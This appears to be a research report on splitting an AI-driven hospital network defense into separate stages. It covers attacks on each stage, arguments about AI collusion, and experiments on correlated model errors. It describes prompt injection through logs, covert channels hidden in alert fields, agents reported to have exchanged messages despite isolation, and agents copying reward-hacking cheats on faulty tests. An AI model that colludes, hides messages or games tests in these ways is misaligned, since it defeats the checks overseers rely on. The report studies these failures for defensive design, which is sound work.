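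OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is a well-documented example of least privilege. Originally, a process with full administrator rights read raw data from anyone who connected, so a programming error in almost any part of it could give a stranger control of the whole machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split this process in two, a method they call privilege separation. One process handles all the network traffic and has no special rights. When it needs to do something that requires such rights, it sends a request to a small monitor process, which checks the request and carries it out.

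The monitor follows a table of the requests that are valid at each point in a login. It accepts some of them only once, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid request. It also doesn't share secrets with the exposed process, which can request a digital signature, for instance, but never receives the private key used to produce it.

After the split, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues examined five known security holes in OpenSSH and found that the new design confined the damage from all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The split barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds on average instead of 0.775. According to OpenSSH's documentation, the developers later made the arrangement mandatory.

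An attacker who captures the exposed process can still exhaust the machine's memory, open connections to neighboring computers and gather information about the system. The attacker can also send the monitor malformed requests to try to find a bug in it, so Provos and colleagues kept the number of valid requests small and urged careful audits of the interface.

OpenSSH's exposed process corresponds to the hospital's detector and assessor, while its monitor both authorizes and acts. The evidence from OpenSSH therefore concerns the hand-off from assessment to authorization, and it applies to the hospital only in part. The monitor checks a password against a database that the exposed process cannot access, so it can decide correctly even when every message it receives comes from an attacker. The hospital's authorizer has no database of infected servers, so it has to rely on evidence from the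 network where the attacker is active. The speed result applies to a policy gate with simple rules, but not to an AI model that needs six seconds per case.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a protection mechanism should refuse access by default, fits a defense system badly. They reason that a mistaken refusal is safe and that people soon notice it. But when the hospital's authorizer mistakenly refuses to isolate an infected server, the worm keeps spreading, and nobody complains that the server wasn't isolated.

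### What an attacker gains at each stage

Suppose the hospital has applied least privilege and the two-key rule throughout. Each system holds only the credentials for its own job. The actuator rejects any permission without a finding signed by the assessor. The switches accept a command only if it carries both the actuator's credential and the authorizer's signature. An attacker then captures one of the four systems.

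| Captured system | What the attacker gains | Who could notice | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Can hide real threats and invent false ones | The assessor, for invented threats; a second detector, for hidden ones | A worm spreads unseen, or false alerts bury the real ones |
| Assessor | Can clear real worms and forge evidence of false ones | The authorizer, if it has evidence of its own | Any response the authorizer would allow against a real worm |
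| Authorizer | Can refuse every response, or permit the harshest one for each finding | The actuator, if it enforces fixed limits; staff who review refusals | No response at all, or a long isolation where a short one would do |
| Actuator | Can ignore permissions and report success | The detector, which still sees the worm's traffic | The worm spreads while the records show a successful isolation |

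A captured detector is much better at hiding threats than at inventing them. At ten seconds per alert, the assessor can examine at most 8,640 alerts a day. With the error rates used earlier, that many false alerts would lead to about one wrongful isolation a day, although an attacker who picked convincing cases would cause more. False alerts do more harm by delaying the assessment of real ones.

A captured detector can hide a worm simply by not reporting it. Because it keeps sending its regular status signal, the default response to a silent detector is never triggered. The hospital can release harmless test worms at random times and check that the detector reports them, but this works only while the captured detector cannot distinguish them from real worms. A second detector from another company, with its own view of the traffic, is a stronger safeguard.

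Attackers can sometimes capture an AI model without breaking into the computer it runs on. A language model that reads logs may follow text that an attacker planted there as an instruction. If the detector copies that text into its alert, the assessor reads it too. One remedy, suggested by OpenSSH's numbered request types, is to build alerts from fixed fields with no room for free text. But such alerts give the assessor little evidence for catching the detector's mistakes. The hospital can partly solve this problem by having the assessor fetch the logs itself, though this exposes the assessor to whatever the attacker wrote in them.

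The assessor is probably the most valuable of the four components to an attacker who wants to deceive, because it interprets the evidence. If the authorizer always agrees with it, a captured assessor controls what the actuator does. Standing permissions have the same effect. In the earlier example, standing approval for ten-minute isolations of office computers saved six seconds, but it would also let a captured assessor disconnect every office in the hospital without the authorizer reviewing any case. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check.

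An authorizer that works correctly can still approve an attacker's plan. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design for large corporate networks in which separate layers propose an action, decide on it, issue permission and verify that permission before the action is executed. The design guarantees that every action it admits carries a verified authorization, provided that every path to action has a correct checkpoint, the keys are intact, and the executed action is identical to the verified one. It does not guarantee that the decision was right. Goujon also argues that only the deciding layer can widen the range of permitted actions by itself, but this holds only while intact components attest to the information the deciding layer receives. The book is conceptual and reports no tests.

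An infected server can sign a false log, so a signature proves which server sent the log but not that its contents are true. The authorizer therefore needs at least one source that neither the assessor nor the suspect server can write to, such as the packet counts that the switches keep.

A captured authorizer that refuses everything is hard to tell from a cautious one. The hospital could have another system review a sample of refusals later, which would not delay the response during an attack. A captured authorizer's permissions are easier to contain than its refusals, because the actuator can enforce limits that no permission overrides, such as a maximum number of isolations per hour and a ban on acting on intensive care systems.

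The two-key rule matters most for the actuator, which could otherwise cut any link without permission. With the second key, a captured actuator can do little beyond failing to act, acting late or reusing an old permission that has no expiry time. The detector is best placed to expose a captured actuator because it can check whether the worm's traffic has stopped. This check requires a connection from the actuator back to the detector, in addition to the three hand-offs.

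The hospital can also record every message in a log that the four systems can add to but not change. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of relying on such records in place of prevention, since a clever attacker may be able to erase them. The log can still help staff work out which system sent false messages.

As a rough illustration, suppose each system has a 1 percent chance of capture in a given year, independently of the others. If a single system does everything, capturing it lets the attacker either disable the defense or turn it on the hospital, so the chance of each is 1 percent. In the divided chain, capturing any one of the four systems is enough to block a response, at least until someone notices, so the chance of a disabled defense rises to 3.9 percent. The attacker needs both the authorizer and the actuator to cut links at will without having to fool anyone, and the chance of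 capturing both is 1 in 10,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 900 if the captures have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because both systems run on the same operating system.

The components are unlikely to be equally easy to capture, and the difference favors the chain. The detector and assessor read data that attackers write, while the authorizer and actuator can work from short messages in a fixed format. That arrangement makes the systems that can act the hardest to reach, as in OpenSSH's privilege separation.

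### Drexler's conditions for collusion

These estimates treat captures as separate events. If components colluded to get past the checks they were meant to apply to one another, they would defeat the two-key rule without any outside attacker. Some AI safety researchers have argued that highly capable AI systems would always collude, which would make mutual checks useless. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls that argument ill-founded and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Drexler's later version of the list, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a condition about communication.

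| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The plan survives some defectors | One defector ruins the plan |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few and narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, mostly out of sight |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | No such shared knowledge |

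Drexler argues that engineers would choose most of the right-hand column anyway. He argues that several competing systems give better answers than one, varied critics catch more faults, and a fixed model that handles each task without memory of the last gives more stable results. He was writing about systems that answer questions, and he assumes that developers can control the information each one receives. A network defense has to act within seconds and run all day, so it meets these conditions less easily.

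How many of the four systems in the hospital's chain must collude depends on the goal. To isolate a healthy ward, the assessor, authorizer and actuator must all cooperate, so one honest system among the three can prevent it. This is the sensitivity to defectors that Drexler wants. But a single dishonest system can let a worm through without colluding with the others. Adding more stages with a veto therefore makes a joint attack harder but sabotage easier. Critics without a veto could instead examine copies of the chain's decisions and report to staff. A conspiracy would then have to include more systems, but none of the critics would have the power to block a response.

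The hospital can partly control how similar its systems are through the models it buys. Copies of one model are the worst choice, because they may arrive at the same plan without communicating. Models from different developers are better, but nobody knows by how much. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations in mistakes, and two models that make different mistakes could still have compatible aims. The hospital could also train its systems to have opposed aims, for instance by rewarding the authorizer for exposing unfounded findings. An authorizer with only that reward would learn to find fault with sound findings too, and the chain would miss more worms, so the authorizer would also need a reward for correct approvals.

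The four systems must communicate, so the hospital can narrow the channels between them but not remove them. Even a narrow channel can carry hidden text. If each alert contains a severity score from 0 to 255, 1,000 alerts a day have room for 1,000 characters, roughly a long paragraph. Choices about timing and about which server to report first add more. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism applies here, since anything that two programs share, including logs, databases and clocks, may carry information between them. In July 2026 a large group of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, so a designer cannot assume that only the planned channels exist.

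Continuous operation creates the repeated decisions that Drexler warns about. The assessor could pass a dubious alert today and the detector could reciprocate tomorrow, which is how cooperation often develops among people who don't trust each other. Drexler proposes starting each case with a fresh copy of the model, so that nothing carries over. But a defense without memory would miss a slow worm that infects one machine a week, because no single case looks alarming. The hospital could keep the history in an ordinary database with fixed fields and let each fresh copy read it. That would preserve most of the benefit of starting fresh, but the database would be a shared mechanism that could itself carry messages.

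Withholding knowledge is the weakest of the six. The hospital does not have to tell the assessor which model is the authorizer, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised against security that depends on an attacker's ignorance of the design, and a capable model could infer much from the format of the messages it receives. Withholding this information may delay collusion, but a design should still work if the components obtain it.

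A four-stage defense can meet Drexler's most important condition at the hand-off from authorization to actuation, because the authorizer and the actuator can each veto a wrongful action. The earlier hand-offs offer less protection, since a detector or assessor can deliberately let a threat through without a partner. Drexler's list cannot settle whether current AI models would collude if they had the chance, which has to be tested in experiments with divided roles.

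### Would smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains the best-known argument that checks between AI systems will stop working. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they, unlike people, could reason reliably about one another's code.

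His example has only two systems. One designs microscopic machines, and its secret goal is to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs, and its secret goal is to fill the universe with paper clips. The designer does not know the checker's goal, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, approving a dangerous design serves its goal better than reporting one, so the check fails even though the two systems have different goals. In a simpler version, the designer hides code for a new superintelligence in its design. The checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two systems, but the human overseers cannot.

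The argument depends on several assumptions. Both systems need goals that reach far beyond their jobs; otherwise a share of the universe would be worth nothing to them. The checker must be able to verify the promise, which Yudkowsky says rules out human-level intelligences. The checker must also gain less from honesty than from the deal, so the argument weakens if operators can catch and replace a dishonest checker. The simpler version also needs an output with room to hide something, such as a blueprint for a new technology. A permission to isolate server 14 for ten minutes has almost no room.

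Critics have most directly questioned the assumption that AI systems can verify each other's promises. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that there may be no explicit formula that fully describes what an AI system values, and that one system may be unsure whether another is deceiving it about its code. A system that checks a promise by reading another's code also has to know that this is the code that will run.

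Other writers think the conclusion holds without verification. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* argues that code inspection and unusual theories of rational choice are plausible routes to an alliance but unnecessary, since people with clashing aims often ally against a common opponent. This version assumes less, but it lacks the guarantee that made Yudkowsky's deal so stable. Alliances of convenience break when one member gains more by leaving, and an operator can try to bring this about by rewarding the first system to report a conspiracy.

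Drexler had anticipated much of this in 2019. He argues that if a superintelligent system could infer, from almost no information, that others like it exist and might cooperate, it would also infer that there are systems unlike itself, including competitors and adversarial judges. It would also recognize that joining a deception is risky or unworkable. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that the case for expecting collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had yet made them explicit. *AGI Ruin* states some of those assumptions but does not show that they hold for every arrangement of systems.

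Drexler needs only one workable arrangement that resists collusion, so showing that a particular arrangement fails does not refute him, whereas Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that every arrangement fail once the systems are smart enough. But a proof that some safe arrangement exists would not help the hospital unless its engineers could find it and confirm that they had built it. Drexler's reply also assumes that the judges are adversarial. If training has left all the systems with compatible hidden aims, correct inferences about one another would encourage them to collude.

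In a later online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating. He asked what such systems could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world some months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and simulated contests between attackers and defenders. He said people could use these systems to build strong defenses first, so that stronger systems would have little room to do harm.

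Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether a defense needs less capability than the level at which collusion becomes reliable. If it does, Drexler's approach can work, at least for a time. Stopping a worm on a hospital network probably requires less than that level, but defending a country against a hostile superintelligence may not. Neither writer offers a way to measure that level.

### When one stage is dangerous alone

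Division may also fail without collusion if one function requires so much general intelligence that the system performing it is dangerous by itself. In the hospital, the assessor is the most likely to be such a system. To recognize a worm that finds a new way into each machine, the assessor needs to know how software fails and anticipate what an intelligent attacker would try next. A system with that knowledge could also write a worm or look for a way out of its own restrictions.

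Privilege separation offers limited help here. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system's interface is secure, because their design relies on it to confine the exposed process. That assumption was reasonable against the attackers of 2003. But an assessor skilled at finding unknown flaws might find one in the operating system that confines it, and could then act without the credentials it was denied.

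In his exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky made a related objection to systems that watch each other, which is that they have to reason about minds and deception. He would rather build a system that reasons about a single engineering problem and sets off an alarm if it starts to reason about minds at all. A defense against intelligent attackers cannot be built that way, because its assessor has to reason about deception whether or not the chain is divided.

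In his essay on the open agency model, Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles and relationships, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same broadly capable model could fill several roles, and Drexler does not claim that division makes every part narrow enough to be harmless. Safety therefore has to come from the limits on each role and from the difficulty of collusion, so a doubt about either counts against the whole scheme.

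A capable assessor is also harder for the authorizer to check. *AGI Ruin* argues that people cannot judge the plans of a system much smarter than they are, and that a plan whose effects they fully understand must come from a system weaker than they are in that field. The same reasoning applies to a weak AI authorizer that reviews a strong assessor. Making the authorizer equally strong restores the check, but the hospital then has a second dangerous system, and the two systems have a reason to bargain with each other.

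A policy gate can limit an action without evaluating the reasons for it, so it does not need to match the assessor's intelligence. A rule that allows at most five isolations an hour, for ten minutes each and never in intensive care, holds however good the assessor's argument is, provided that the assessor cannot tamper with the gate. Yudkowsky's argument about plans has much less force against a short list of reversible steps whose effects the hospital already knows. But five isolations an hour would not stop a worm that doubles every few seconds. To stop it, the hospital would have to let the gate approve larger steps, which a captured assessor could then use to shut the hospital down.

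## Experiments on whether separate AI systems make separate mistakes

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail independently. These systems, including language models, usually fail together more often than chance would explain. How much this weakens a divided chain depends on how rare the errors are and whether both systems use the same evidence.

Most of the experiments apply to the hand-off from assessment to authorization, where a second system judges a case that the first has already judged. The few tests with different sensors apply to the hand-off from detection to assessment. No experiment applies to the hand-off from authorization to actuation, because an actuator that only checks a permission makes no judgment of its own.

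### Twenty-seven launch programs

Some engineers of the 1980s hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The approach relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a small missile defense program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

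In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor, so each version combined assessment and authorization. All 27 worked from the same radar data. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

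Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although their separate failure rates would lead us to expect less than one shared failure if they failed independently.

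The shared failures came from ordinary misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification. Separate assessors in a network defense could also make the same mistakes, since a backup that closely resembles a worm is hard for any assessor to classify.

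Students wrote these programs, which all solved the same problem and were at most a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as specified. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

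Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48 programs. The common mistake was harder to outvote because two of a group's three members could share it, so nearly a third of the groups still failed on some cases.

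### The same wrong answers

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they have more opportunity to acquire the same misconceptions than students at two universities had. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that keep each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

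On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with data on 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even so, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

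Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models agree on errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points.

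This measure is of little use for yes-or-no verdicts, which can be wrong in only one way. If the hospital's assessor and authorizer both mistake a backup for a worm, they necessarily agree. The measure is more useful when the assessor has to identify the type of threat. If the authorizer would mistake one worm for another in the same way as the assessor, it will approve a response that doesn't stop the actual worm.

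Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more often than that, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and using Mamba, a different architecture from the usual one, did not seem enough to break the pattern. Both teams studied models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show whether the trend has continued.

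Improving two models can reduce the mistakes they share while making each less effective at catching the other's mistakes. Suppose both models' error rates fall from 10 percent to 2 percent, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5. They now make the same mistake on about 1 percent of cases, down from 2.8 percent. But each model catches only about half of the other's mistakes, down from 72 percent.

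Models also grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent. Kim and colleagues saw the mechanism in their own data, where a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. An authorizer from the same developer as the assessor may therefore be most lenient toward the mistakes the hospital most needs it to catch. A hospital that tests a model by having a similar one grade it would also underestimate the model's error rate.

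### Why mixing model families helped so little

Buying the assessor and the authorizer from different developers seems the obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested something close to this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families. The models had 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They judged whether claims from five datasets were true or false. The datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text follows from another, and the tone of film reviews. The experiment covered 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

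The false agreement rate is the share of all false claims that both models accept. The researchers read each model's verdict from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. False agreement differed less, at 8.9 percent for mixed pairs and 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With a second kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

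The sample is part of the reason. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in mixed-family pairs, and both were less accurate than the rest. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them and split false agreement into the two terms of the joint-error formula.

| First kind of probe, three families | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
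| Error correlation | 0.364 | 0.295 |
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| False agreement added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

These models erred so often that many of their mistakes would have coincided by chance. Greater diversity does not reduce that chance overlap. It reduced the remaining overlap by about one percentage point, and this reduction was no longer clear when the team compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing particular pairs on its own data than from checking who made them.

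The result may differ when errors are as rare as in the hospital's chain, where nearly all shared errors come from correlation. Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce wrongful isolations from about 3.7 to 2.7 a day. This assumes that mixing families lowers the correlation as much for rare errors as for common ones, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test.

In these experiments, accuracy helped more than diversity. Reading the first kind of probe instead of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the answers' errors (0.28 versus 0.25), so the improvement came from better individual judgments.

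They also trained a detector to pick out likely false agreements among the claims both models accepted. On the dataset of simple facts, the 10 percent of claims it ranked most suspicious contained 78 percent of the false agreements. When they trained it on the other four datasets instead, the figure fell to 38 percent. A hospital could train such a detector on its old false alarms, but a new kind of attack would fall outside that training data, as the simple facts did in the second test.

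### Nine judges and two votes

If one extra model adds little, a hospital might try a whole panel, but nine models together carried only about two votes' worth of independent information in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gorbett and colleagues cite. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

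Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models, which averaged 0.39, and put it into a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so the average of the nine correlated judgments is about as stable as the average of two independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. At the same correlation, the hospital's three reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers.

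The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, while its best single member scored 71.8 percent. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. When the real panel was unanimous, it was wrong on 9.1 percent of items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02 percent. A hospital should therefore be cautious about assuming that its reviewers are almost certainly right when they all agree.

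Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, much as Gorbett and colleagues found. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. On two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers, the panel was again worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes.

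Ambiguous sentence pairs, on which the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading instead of a mistake, explain only a small part of the effect. When Kohli checked the 179 pairs on which at least 80 percent of the people had agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes.

Models can still all fail on the same question more often than the average correlation between pairs suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models and measured how often all of them failed at once, since no method of choosing among their answers can then give a correct one. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, this rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high as pairwise correlation implied. On multiple-choice questions it was close to zero, even for some of the same science questions, perhaps because at least one of many models is likely to pick the right option. Much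 of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, but an assessor that has to explain unfamiliar traffic faces an open-ended question. A panel of assessors may therefore fail together more often than those tests suggest.

### Cheating that passes from one agent to another

The experiments so far kept the models apart, but the components of a divided chain read one another's messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents can pick up bad behavior from such messages, in this case reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

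Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tailoring the code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which in most conditions was labeled accepted or rejected.

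| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most worrying for a divided chain. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. An authorizer can correctly refuse a bad finding and still leave an example in the record that other components copy.

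A record can spread cheating by suggesting that the system tolerates it or by showing an agent code that works. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat under different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted". Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that code which passes the tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such sentence. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, so the example itself has an effect.

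In larger groups, cheating spread step by step. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task.

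Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no label, but 82 percent cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

The models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore help more against behavior that spreads by copying than against shared misreadings, because one resistant component can stop the spread. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so a hospital can't assume that a model that resists in one setting will resist in every setting.

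All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. If something similar happens in a defense system, the hospital's shared log could do harm. If the assessor reads in the log that the authorizer approved one poorly supported finding, it may accept weak evidence in later cases, and its errors will increasingly match the authorizer's. Any correlation between their errors that staff measured before installation would then no longer hold.

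Switching to a new agent between problems seems to reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. This gives some support to Drexler's proposal to handle each case with a fresh copy of a model.

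### Systems that look at different evidence

In nearly all of these experiments, both systems judged the same material. The hospital's assessor has its own evidence from the suspect server, so an unusual burst of traffic is less likely to mislead both it and the detector.

The language-model experiments also used ordinary exam questions, factual claims and programming problems, with no attacker choosing cases to fool two systems at once. The measured correlations between systems' mistakes may therefore be lower than they would be in a network under attack.

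*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors because they fail for different physical reasons. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar may register objects that aren't there. This reasoning is plausible, but only measurement could confirm that the errors are uncorrelated.

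*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines whether carmakers could save on testing by using two recognition systems. If the systems failed independently, carmakers could show that both fail together less than once in a million cases by showing that each fails less than once in a thousand. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with different data, designs and starting points. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.6.

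They then gave each network its own flat view of the same three-dimensional digit, with up to five views standing in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more than the other kinds of diversity did, but the networks remained far from independent. A badly formed digit is probably hard to read from any side. Likewise, an unusual backup may look suspicious both in the hospital's traffic and in the list of programs on its server. The researchers also trained the networks to make different mistakes. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but each network became less accurate.

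Different sensors can also fail together because of the equipment that connects them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before a car combines its sensor readings, and calibration errors that shift the readings while every sensor still appears to work. The hospital could have the same problem if the traffic monitor and the server logs use the same clock. If the clock jumps by a minute between two entries, the assessor may match a burst of traffic with the wrong login, even though both sensors correctly recorded what happened.

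## Experiments that split proposing, approving and executing among AI systems

A reviewer protects the hospital only if it can stop the action. In several recent experiments, researchers had separate programs propose, approve and execute an action, then measured how much harm still occurred. A fixed gate between an AI agent and its computer stopped most attacks. Splitting a job among several AI agents without such a gate often led to more harm than using a single agent.

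All of these experiments start from a request or a proposed action, so they are relevant to the hand-offs from assessment to authorization and from authorization to actuation, but not to the one from detection to assessment.

### A gate between the agent and the machine

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design similar to the later half of a divided chain. A planner drafts an action on a Windows computer. A policy gate with 17 rules allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor, which holds the necessary privileges, checks the approval again and carries out the action. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. In the hospital's terms, the planner does the last part of the assessor's job, the gate is the authorizer and the executor is the actuator.

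Jing assumed that an attacker already controls the AI agent and can propose anything, but cannot change the gate, its rules or the log. Jing ran 313 test cases on eight versions of the system, most of which added protections to the one before. The cases consisted of 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 faults, such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on any version, so the main results cover the other 117.

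| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full design, with approvals and logging | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of files before they run | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox in the last row limits which files a program can change, whatever command it receives. The gate stopped 64 of the 115 attacks that succeeded without it, and the sandbox later stopped 27 of the remaining 36. A sandbox limits the damage after a wrong approval but doesn't judge proposals. The hospital's switches would do the same if they refused every command to disconnect intensive care.

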